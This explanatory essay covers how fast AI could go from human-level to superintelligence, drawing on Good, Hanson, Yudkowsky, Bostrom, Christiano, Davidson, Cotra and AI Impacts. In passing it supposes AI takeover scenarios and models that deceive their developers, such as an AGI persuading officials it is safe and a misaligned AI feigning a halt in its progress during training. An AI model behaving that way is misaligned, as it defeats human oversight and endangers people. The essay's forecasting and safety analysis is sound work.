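# Slow and fast AI takeoff: what continuous progress means, and how much work AI could do before it could take over

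## What AI takeoff is and why its speed is disputed

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, together with the changes in the world that follow. People who think about the future of AI have long disagreed about how much time this would take, with estimates ranging from hours to decades. The speed matters because it affects how much warning people would get and how much they could do with it.

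Takeoff is the period between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that does nearly all cognitive work, such as writing software, preparing a legal case or planning an experiment, about as well as human professionals do. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Neither threshold is sharp, since an AI system may outdo professional mathematicians well before it can run a hotel. Anyone who estimates the length of takeoff therefore has to choose when it starts and ends.

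The choice of milestone can change a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use. The dates have aged, but the 69-year gap between two milestones that sound nearly the same is still informative. Agreeing on terms would not settle every dispute. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

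Companies make AI more capable by running more chips and by finding algorithms that get more out of each chip. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles its chips and finds a training method that reaches the same result with half the computation has raised its effective compute fourfold. The distinction matters for takeoff speed because adding chips requires factories, power stations and usually years, whereas a company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already owns.

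As of December 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. AI therefore already does part of the work of improving AI, and the oldest argument about takeoff is about where that leads.

### From Good's argument to Bostrom's three speeds

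In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

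Good did not say how long the explosion would take. The closest he came was a remark about cost. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. On that view, the gap between the two is small. He was much more confident about the explosion itself, which he thought would "unquestionably" follow. It is hard to see what justifies that confidence, because each new machine might be harder to design than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability, the sequence slows down instead of exploding.

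Good also expected that, until somebody built the ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in close partnership. The machines would contribute speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and the people would contribute imagination. Later writers tend to leave this out when they quote him.

The speed of an intelligence explosion became a subject of its own in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it for several weeks on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is a sound effect that stands for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

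Yudkowsky's case began from the idea that AI, unlike every earlier technology, could improve the inventor. Better tools leave the human brain much as it was, but an AI that rewrites its own code becomes better at inventing. Past some level of competence, Yudkowsky argued, each improvement would help the AI find the next, and its abilities would climb steeply to near the limits of its hardware. This could happen inside one project while the rest of the world carried on as before. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the same exchange, he argued that such self-improvement should either stall quickly or keep accelerating. Steady progress at a pace that suits humans would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

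Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep them to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The real case he gave that came close was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had shown the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everybody else. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having displaced anyone. Hanson argued that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a project that shuts itself off from that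 community loses most of its source of progress.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved the wrong part. Suppose a component accounts for 5% of a team's performance, and the team makes it 50% better. The team as a whole gains 2.5%, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If the component accounts for half of performance, the same step gives 25%, and the process is much more likely to continue. Copying and pasting text is a small component, because improving it doesn't improve the brain that has to come up with good sentences. An AI that improves its own thinking is working on the large component. Hanson was unpersuaded. He pointed out that the economy is already full of loops in which one kind of growth speeds another: a larger population has more ideas, and cheaper transport allows larger markets. Together these loops have usually produced ordinary exponential growth,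 with rare jumps to a faster rate. A foom would need a loop much stronger than all the effects that work against it.

The Engelbart example suggests that clever tools don't give a small team a large lead, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can do most of the team's thinking, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind. As of 2026, AI does much of the work of AI development, as Yudkowsky expected, but in several competing companies at once, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

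Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would race ahead of the world or many would advance together, and less about speed. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky as predicting that a single AI would go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week, growing in capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Yudkowsky corrected him. He expected the AI to take some number of years to reach the critical point, then to gain two to six orders of magnitude before it could build machines out of individual molecules, and more after that. He wrote that a foom that took two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson also expected enormous acceleration, but he thought the decisive technology would be emulations, software copies of scanned human brains. Matthew Barnett's survey of the terminology, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*,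 notes that Hanson argued such machines could make the world economy double in months, and that it is inaccurate to describe him as expecting slow growth in AI capabilities. But Hanson denied that one project would leave the others behind, and he found it hard to see how the leading emulation project could be much more than a year ahead of the next.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom shifted attention to how long takeoff would last. He measured it from the point at which a system is roughly human-level to the point at which its intelligence vastly exceeds that of present-day humanity combined, which is harder to reach than surpassing the best individual humans. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that Bostrom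 chose these bands by considering what people could do in each. Over decades, governments and other institutions can respond, and researchers can test each stronger system before they build the next. If takeoff lasts only hours, they can do almost none of this, and much would depend on what happens inside the one project where it occurs.

Later writers kept Bostrom's terms more often than his timescales. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord use "fast" for a takeoff of months, weeks or days, and "slow" for one of years or decades. Bostrom would call takeoffs of six months and three years both moderate, but they would call the first fast and the second slow. Yudkowsky offered his two-year foom as a version of the most abrupt scenario in the literature, yet it is moderate on Bostrom's scale and slow on theirs. Other writers, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, stopped using duration as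 the main measure. Christiano defines slow takeoff by the growth of world output.

### The shape of the path and the order of events

Two separate matters underlie the disagreement over words. One is how long takeoff lasts and how smooth it is. Length and smoothness can vary independently. AI might improve very quickly along a predictable curve, or it might improve slowly for years and then jump.

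The other is the order in which abilities arrive, specifically whether AI that can do months of expert work will come before AI that could seize lasting control of the world against human opposition, and if so, by how much. The first would be extremely useful, for example in medicine or in research on how to keep AI under control, while the second would be extremely dangerous. Knowing when AGI will arrive or how long takeoff will last doesn't tell us the order.

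Two worlds could end up with the same superintelligent system, one after two years of having AI nearly as capable and the other after only two weeks. With two years, people could see how such systems fail in ordinary use, change how they train them, pass laws, and use the systems to help control their successor. A research group could barely finish its first round of tests in two weeks.

Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A slow takeoff leaves time to test AI slightly below human level and to get governments on board, while a sudden one comes with little warning. The drawback he sees in a slow takeoff is that many competing governments and companies would shape the result, so there would be plenty of chances to influence events but no single place from which anyone could control them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of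 bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that slow takeoff seems more likely to go well but is not unambiguously safer. It points out that AI would already have transformed the economy, and probably society, before the most dangerous systems existed, so people would have to deal with those systems during an upheaval.

The two years in the first world are also much less useful if the nearly-as-capable systems could already take over, because the danger then begins as soon as the useful work does and the extra time is spent at risk. A short interval, on the other hand, could still contain a lot of research. AI systems can work in many copies at once and faster than people do, although more copies would not make a parliament vote sooner or shorten a year-long trial. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008. A processor running at two billion cycles per second completes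 about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century, and he regarded that whole range as a narrow window that looks wide only because humans live inside it. Partly for such reasons, some of Bostrom's critics would measure takeoff by the work needed to make AI safe instead of by calendar time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* concedes that this is harder to measure.

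## What "slow" and "fast" measure

Much of the debate about takeoff speed uses a definition that Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. World output is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world's economies produce in a year.

Suppose output grows by 8%, 15%, 25% and 40% in four successive years. It has then more than doubled, since 1.08 × 1.15 × 1.25 × 1.40 is about 2.17. If it doubles again in the fifth year, the takeoff was slow. Now suppose growth in the first four years is only 3%, 3%, 5% and 15%, which brings output to 1.28 times its starting level. If output then doubles in the fifth year, the takeoff was fast.

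Christiano's rule measures how gradually growth accelerates, not how long takeoff lasts. Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19% a year, but takes almost five years at 15%. An economy that grew by 15% a year for two decades would become sixteen times larger, but if it then doubled in a single year, the takeoff would count as fast because output had not first doubled within four years. Christiano expected the same pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. To look for exceptions in economic history, the research group AI Impacts generalized the rule: before output doubles in *n* years, it should already have doubled in 4*n* years or less.

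Christiano chose output because he thought its growth would be a good guide to other large effects of AI, including military ones. He expected that years before anyone built AI that could double the economy in a year, people would have weaker AI that could raise growth to perhaps 50% a year.

### "Slower takeoff means faster progress"

Christiano headed part of his 2018 essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress", referring to progress in the years before superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives in 2035 after a fast takeoff, the economy of 2033 looks fairly ordinary, because weaker AI has turned out not to be very useful. If it arrives in 2035 after a slow takeoff, the economy of 2033 is already growing faster than any economy in history, because AI has had larger effects earlier.

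Yudkowsky calls this way of putting it "disingenuous" in his comments on the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He points out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI to have its large effects at a later date. They expect those effects earlier only relative to the moment when superintelligence becomes possible, which they tend to place further in the future. On the graph Yudkowsky would draw, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast line peaks, and peaks after it.

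Both of them can be right, because Christiano measures back from the arrival of superintelligence and Yudkowsky measures forward from the present. But Yudkowsky is right that people who hear that slow takeoff means earlier effects may conclude that its believers expect a transformed economy sooner than everyone else does. The definition implies nothing about calendar dates.

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the word "slow" because most people hear it as a claim about calendar time, while Christiano's followers use it to mean smooth. The post argues that a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner, because each generation of AI helps to build the next from early on, whereas a sudden takeoff suggests that AI contributed little to its own development until near the end. Its main concern is that policymakers will hear "slow" and assume they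 have plenty of time. It proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or the older "soft" and "hard".

Readers of the post pointed out that these words are also imprecise. In one reader's example, superintelligence requires about three times as much computation as the first AI able to transform the economy. Developers might need decades of steady growth in computing power to build that first AI, then reach superintelligence a year later. Progress would be smooth and takeoff short, but superintelligence would still have been a long way off for most of that time. Another reader noted that people also mean very different durations by "slow" and recommended giving a start point, an end point and a number instead.

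### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Tom Davidson did that in a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that people do with their brains or could do remotely, so some of a plumber's work counts. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do it within a year if they made it a priority, even if none of them do. "Automate" means that there are enough chips to run all the copies of the AI needed to replace the people who do those tasks.

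Davidson admits the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as driverless vehicles, might pass a 5% threshold, and by the time AI reached 50%, it might already have transformed the world. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of that goes to workers, so AI that could do a fifth of their work could add about $10 trillion a year.

To estimate how long takeoff would last, Davidson divided a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. The speed is how quickly developers increase the effective compute in their largest training runs. If this grew about threefold a year, as he thought it would without help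 from AI, takeoff would take eight years. He then built a simulation in which AI does more and more of the research on chips and algorithms. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff took about five years, and when he varied the inputs across many runs, the median was about three years.

Davidson adjusted these results for things the simulation left out. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he put the chance of takeoff lasting less than three months at about 10%, less than a year at 25%, less than three years at 50% and less than ten years at 80%, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. He warned that the numbers were not robust. They depended heavily on how much computation AGI would need, which he put at around 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms. With 10^31 instead, the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from 25% to 40%.

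Davidson's estimates also depended on which tasks he counted. He expected AI to automate AI research earlier than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive work, it would already be doing much more than 20% of AI research. When he measured takeoff from 20% of AI research to all of it, his estimated chance of a takeoff shorter than three years fell from 50% to 30%.

Davidson's forecast is now more than three years old, and AI has advanced faster than his model assumed. *Takeoff speeds update* ran the model again with newer data. Effective compute had been growing about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive version. The update also estimated that AI systems in late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. Based on that estimate, it put the computation needed for full automation at about 2 × 10^32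 operations, roughly 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed. The forecast date for full automation of the economy moved from around 2040 to around 2030.

In the update's central scenario, AI can do 20% of AI research and development by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of it by the end of 2028. Going from 20% to 100% therefore takes two years, compared with Davidson's earlier median of five. AI has probably passed the 20% milestone already, since it writes most of the code at the leading companies, but coding is only part of the research and there is no agreed way to measure the whole. It is much less clear whether AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive work in the entire economy. According to the update, the AI of late 2024 very likely could not.

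Davidson also dislikes the word "slow". *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the futures he describes to the face of Mount Everest. Each point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours, but nobody would want to ski down it.

### After AGI

Davidson's measure ends at AGI, where Bostrom's older one begins. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year unless people chose to slow down. AGI would let a developer increase its research effort on algorithms more than tenfold, and algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year. If takeoff went as he expected, the same takeoff would last between three and four years if measured from when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks to superintelligence, but only a few months if measured from AGI.

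Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that AGI and superintelligence are too loosely defined to serve as the endpoints for measuring takeoff. People who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a mild version of it. That leaves more progress to make before superintelligence, so their takeoff sounds longer than it would under a stricter definition. One response is to add narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for instance, forecasts dates for both the full automation of coding and superintelligence.

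Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the human pace of the past twenty years or so, these fields make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. For example, if AI reaches that point in 2028, and batteries improve as much in 2030 as they would have in ten years of human research, the measure for batteries in 2030 is ten.

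On the fast view Cotra describes, AI spends months improving its own software until it is far beyond human ability, while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months or even days, it develops technologies that people would have needed centuries to develop. On the slow view, progress can't speed up that much until AI has also automated the physical side of its own production, including chip factories and power supply. Physical technology therefore starts to accelerate before AI can do all of a scientist's work, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Cotra thinks most people who doubt that AI is an existential danger expect no takeoff. In their view, AI might make research modestly faster, or only prevent a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

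Her yardstick makes it easier to see why the disagreement matters. A country with a six-month lead in AI can probably impose its will on the rest if that lead gives it weapons centuries ahead of theirs, but probably not if the weapons are one year ahead. The yardstick also counts inventions that nobody sells, which output would miss. But there is no obvious way to combine years of progress in different fields into one number. AI might design a hundred years' worth of new materials while spacecraft advance by two years, because somebody still has to build and launch the spacecraft.

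### The case against output

Output has a large advantage over the other yardsticks because statisticians already measure it. Davidson concedes that the share of cognitive tasks AI can do will be hard to measure in practice, and that the tasks change as the economy does. He still prefers it to output because AI might become vastly more capable while bottlenecks keep output from reflecting it.

Some bottlenecks come from goods that AI doesn't make cheaper. Suppose households spend $100, half on things that AI can make cheaply and half on things that it can't. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the same shopping costs $55. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the shopping still costs just over $50, so the further thousandfold improvement saves only about $5. In reality people would buy more of whatever had become cheap, so the official figures would move somewhat differently,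 but the expensive half would still limit growth.

AI's small share of the economy can also hide its progress. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on total output until shortly before it transforms everything. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of output and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. If the AI part doubles every year, total output completes a four-year doubling by the end of year seven, when the whole economy is growing by 37% a year. That is on course to be a slow takeoff. If the AI part grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins early in year two, when output is only about 26% higher than it was four years earlier. That takeoff is fast, even though the AI part's growth rate stayed constant.

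Output also depends on how quickly people adopt the technology. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) describe the usual sequence for a technology with many uses. The technology gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and only then does it measurably affect productivity. Davidson guessed that AI might go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but that businesses and governments would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because workers would resist being replaced and people would be reluctant to hand important decisions to machines. He was not confident about this, since AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and release them all at once, or very capable AI might persuade regulators to remove the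 obstacles.

Evidence of slow adoption can mislead people about capabilities. *Heretical thoughts on AI* describes barriers to AI's economic impact. These barriers are a reason to expect gradual progress with little economic effect, but one reader of the post noticed that some people took them as a reason to expect sudden progress.

Yudkowsky thinks output would give no warning. In the scenario he considers most likely, the economy grows by about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds, without passing through any intermediate growth rate. He doubts that weaker AI would raise growth much before then. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, but approval takes far longer, so AI that designs one in an hour adds very little. Self-driving cars face similar obstacles. World output tends to stay on trend because so many institutions hold it there, and he expects this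 to continue until some AI is powerful enough to ignore them.

Christiano's definition can cover even this scenario. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests putting a dollar value on whatever the AI builds for its own purposes after humanity is gone. Measured this way, output would double almost at once with no four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff would count as fast, as Yudkowsky says it would be. The definition would therefore classify the takeoff correctly, but too late for anyone to use the result.

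Daniel Kokotajlo made the most detailed case against measuring takeoff speed by economic output in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that the measure should be the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and the acceleration of output, but there is little reason to expect the two to follow after the same delay. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be a very effective adviser to a political faction and still be far too expensive to replace office workers. Seizing power, as Hernán Cortés did in Mexico in two years, can also be quicker than rebuilding an economy, which requires new products and factories.

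Kokotajlo supported this with the history of European empires. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. World output still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. If takeoff is like a much faster Industrial Revolution, as Christiano has described it, the decisive events could come before economic growth speeds up.

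A reader replied with population figures, which track output fairly well in economies where most people live near subsistence. The United Kingdom's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, which was already fast by earlier standards, then by 0.39% a year until 1700 and 0.76% a year until 1820. On these figures, growth had clearly accelerated in one of the leading countries before 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the historical case was weaker than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. He kept his main point, which doesn't depend on the history.

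Kokotajlo would define slow takeoff by the conditions that people care about in the period before the point of no return. AI would cause smaller failures that people could learn from, there would be many different kinds of AI system instead of copies of one, and the public would be alarmed. Progress would be spread across many projects, and the world would already have become strange. Output can grow gradually without these conditions. For example, a government might requisition the country's computing centres and build an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI might persuade officials that it is safe, and the point of no return would pass with little warning. Because the AGI is so expensive, the economy would grow gradually, doubling over four years before it first doubled within one. Christiano's definition makes this a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo would call it fast, and people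 living through it would have good reason to agree. He admits that his definition is too loose to settle a bet, whereas output can settle one, though usually only after the outcome is no longer in doubt.

### Output in 2026

A gap between AI capability and economic output already exists. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how much data centre construction had raised US output by the third quarter of 2026. Spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3% of output, but about three-quarters of it went on imports, which don't count towards domestic production. He estimated that the construction had therefore raised output by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

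These effects come from spending on AI, and any company that builds something expensive has similar effects. A takeoff would show up as AI making workers and machines more productive. Furman sees signs of that, but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reach a similar conclusion and think the recent improvement in US productivity mostly began before generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that the amount the economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, adjusted for how hard firms are using both, rose by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Furman is more hopeful about the future. In July he predicted that growth in output per hour would rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, and rejected the 10% that some people in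 Silicon Valley hope for, according to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, a Chinese news report. Even 10% would fall far short of the 19% annual growth that doubles output in four years, unless people also worked a great many more hours.

World output has been growing by roughly 3% a year. Suppose that superintelligence arrives at the start of 2029 and output doubles during that year. For the takeoff to count as slow under Christiano's definition, output would also have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. With 3% growth in 2025 and 2026, that would require growth of about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Otherwise the takeoff would count as fast, even if every measure of AI's abilities had risen along a smooth curve for a decade. If regulation or a shortage of factories kept output from doubling in 2029, the economy might complete its first four-year doubling in the early 2030s.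 The takeoff would then count as slow, even though superintelligence had arrived several years earlier.

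## What "continuous" progress means

Many people in the debate care less about world output than about how smoothly AI's abilities rise. They ask whether AI progress will be "continuous", but the word has at least three senses, and a takeoff could be continuous in one sense but not another.

### Unbroken, on trend, or in small steps

The mathematical definition of "continuous" is not much use in the debate about AI takeoff. In mathematics, a quantity changes continuously if its change can be made as small as you like by looking at a short enough stretch of time, so it never skips a value. Suppose an AI goes from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours and passes through every level in between. That progress is continuous, even though it would look like a vertical line on a chart covering a century. But companies release AI models one at a time, so the ability of the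 best available model rises in steps, which makes AI progress discontinuous even in years when it is slow.

Continuous progress usually means progress that stays on trend. Powerful AI arrives roughly when an extrapolation of past progress would have predicted, and no single project leaps far ahead of everything that came before it. Continuous progress can still produce large differences in power. Rifles improved gradually, yet they gave the countries that could make them an enormous advantage over those that could not. AI could also improve itself without departing from the trend, because slightly weaker AI would already have been helping with the research. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the same point about an intelligence explosion, which would "not strictly" be a discontinuity because each step would be only a little faster than the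 last. If growth became fast enough, people living through it might not notice the difference between it and a discontinuity.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, uses a more practical sense in *Continuity Assumptions*. He asks whether there will be systems between today's and the dangerous ones, similar enough to both that people can learn from them. Suppose a developer regularly tests a large model for deception while training it. If abilities grow gradually, the developer will see a model that is bad at deceiving before one that is good at it. The developer can study the weaker model, see which remedies work on it, and slow or stop the training if the trend looks bad. If there is a wide gap between systems, the first model the developer sees that deceives well will be too capable to be caught. Kulveit thinks most reasoning about how to make AI safe depends on which of these a person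 expects, although he also says that continuity doesn't make AI safe.

One reader of Kulveit's post imagined a new learning algorithm that takes a model from nothing to preschool level on the first day and to superintelligence on the second. Intermediate systems would exist, but each would last only minutes, and nobody would learn anything from them. Kulveit replied that the developer could still stop at around human level, given good monitoring, and that such a fast-learning algorithm would probably have had impressive predecessors. Another reader doubted that the developer would know when to stop, since a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving. The first reader also expected people to waste even two years, but thought thirty years would be different. So small steps help only if people have time to act between them, and people disagree about how much time they need.

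The same reader raised a problem that more time wouldn't solve. Suppose that yesterday's AI could not have killed everyone, but today's, which is only slightly better, can. Good behaviour by yesterday's AI is then weak evidence about today's, because yesterday's never had the option. Kulveit answered that people should try to keep the world in a state where no single AI can kill everyone, which is more a goal than a prediction.

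### What the two camps disagree about

"Continuous" is arguably a bad name for what separates Christiano from Yudkowsky, because both expect progress to come in steps and differ over how large and how frequent the steps will be. Christiano expects many modest improvements that arrive steadily once a field attracts a lot of money. Yudkowsky leaves more room for a few large insights whose timing nobody can predict.

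Extrapolating from the past few years works well when progress comes from many small improvements and badly when it comes from a few large insights, even though neither path is mathematically continuous. In one hypothetical world, improvements arrive at random moments, fifty a year on average, and each adds one point to AI's ability. In another, insights also arrive at random, but only once every two years on average, and each adds a hundred points. Ability grows by an average of fifty points a year in both. In the first world, it grows by between 36 and 64 points in about 95% of years. In the second, it doesn't grow at all in about 61% of years and grows by a hundred points or more in the rest.

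An S-shaped curve is continuous, but it is notoriously hard to extrapolate until the bend has passed. Anyone who has seen three or four steps of a staircase with equal steps can predict the next, even though the staircase is discontinuous. "Regular" and "irregular" would describe the dispute better than "continuous" and "discontinuous", since the camps disagree about how closely future AI progress will resemble past progress.

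Even these words don't specify what is supposed to be regular. Another reader of Kulveit's post pointed out that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares do expect some curves to look smooth in hindsight, but doubt that those curves will matter most in practice or that anyone can identify the right ones beforehand. Kulveit replied that he expects some curves to jump, but mostly ones that nobody cares about. The two sides could therefore disagree about which curves matter even if they agreed on the shape of every curve.

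*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity has improved along a straight line, but nobody could have said in advance how well a model would play chess at a given level of perplexity, and nobody knows where on the line an AI becomes able to kill everyone. This is a good reason not to use a trend line to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, but a weaker reason to expect a jump in ability from one system to the next, because a dangerous ability might itself develop gradually.

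### Fast is not the same as jumpy

Speed and smoothness can vary independently, and history offers an example of each combination.

| | Close to the trend throughout | A large jump above the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Computer-generated faces, 2014–2018 | Explosives, 1945 |
| Slow | Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Tall structures, from prehistory to 1311 |

In 2014, AI could generate small, crude, black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 the pictures looked almost like photographs, after many minor improvements and larger computers. The other three examples come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), a study of sudden advances in technology. Chess programs' ratings rose for 34 years without ever getting ten years ahead of their trend. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to become roughly four times as powerful for their weight,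 and the first nuclear weapons were then about two thousand times as powerful for their weight as the best chemical explosives. The tallest structures took some seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen. The Egyptians then reached 146 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

An AI takeoff could be fast or slow, and either kind could be continuous or discontinuous. For example, AI that does AI research might get from AGI to superintelligence in a year through twenty models, each a little better than the one before, which would be fast but continuous. A takeoff would be slow but discontinuous if a single discovery put one company years ahead in a week and the rest of the way to superintelligence then took two decades.

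### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. It divides the improvement since the last data point by the previous yearly progress, then subtracts the years that have passed. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by two units a year, and now stands at 800. The 200-unit improvement would have taken a hundred years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

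For an exponential trend, the same calculation works with doublings. If a technology's performance used to double every ten years but has grown eightfold in the past ten, it has doubled three times. That is thirty years of progress in ten years, so the jump is twenty years.

The measure has some odd consequences. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes all of the century's expected progress in one day, the jump is zero, because the technology has only caught up with the trend. The first item of any kind is an infinitely large jump, because no amount of time at a rate of zero would have produced it. AI Impacts sets these first items aside, arguing that the first of something rarely matters unless it also improves a broader quantity that people were already measuring, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

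The group called a jump substantial if it was worth at least ten years of past progress and large if it was worth at least a hundred. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group collected about ninety suggested examples from acquaintances, social media, a public bounty and image searches for steep graphs. It then looked for usable data and ended up with 38 trends. Twenty of them contained substantial jumps, 88 in total, of which 39 were large.

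Many of these were artefacts of thin or noisy data. A researcher judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and only fourteen of the large ones did, caused by ten events. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the fourteen. On average a trend had one every thousand years or so, yet these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Because the group went looking for jumps, it treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common they are elsewhere. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years.

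Several of the ten events that Grace (2020) describes in *Discontinuous progress in history* look much less impressive on a slightly different measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about two thousand years ahead of the trend in the time it took to send a short message. But it needed 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in energy per unit of cost. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War, fired about 25 miles into the air; the previous record was about one mile. But it was a poor weapon, with a small payload and little accuracy, and Grace suspects that people could have built something like it earlier but had no reason to.

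The choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of measure. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the growth of warships was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper until it becomes vertical at a fixed date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. AI Impacts normally assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless the data clearly show otherwise, and it recognises a new, faster trend only after two unusual points in a row. These rules are sensible, but another group could reasonably choose different ones.

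A less subjective method is to fit several curves to part of the data and see which best predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* does this for four measures of AI capability and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three. The acceleration appears to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Choosing the candidate curves still takes judgment, though, and a curve that fits past data can predict badly. The hyperbola that made the *Great Eastern* look almost normal also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

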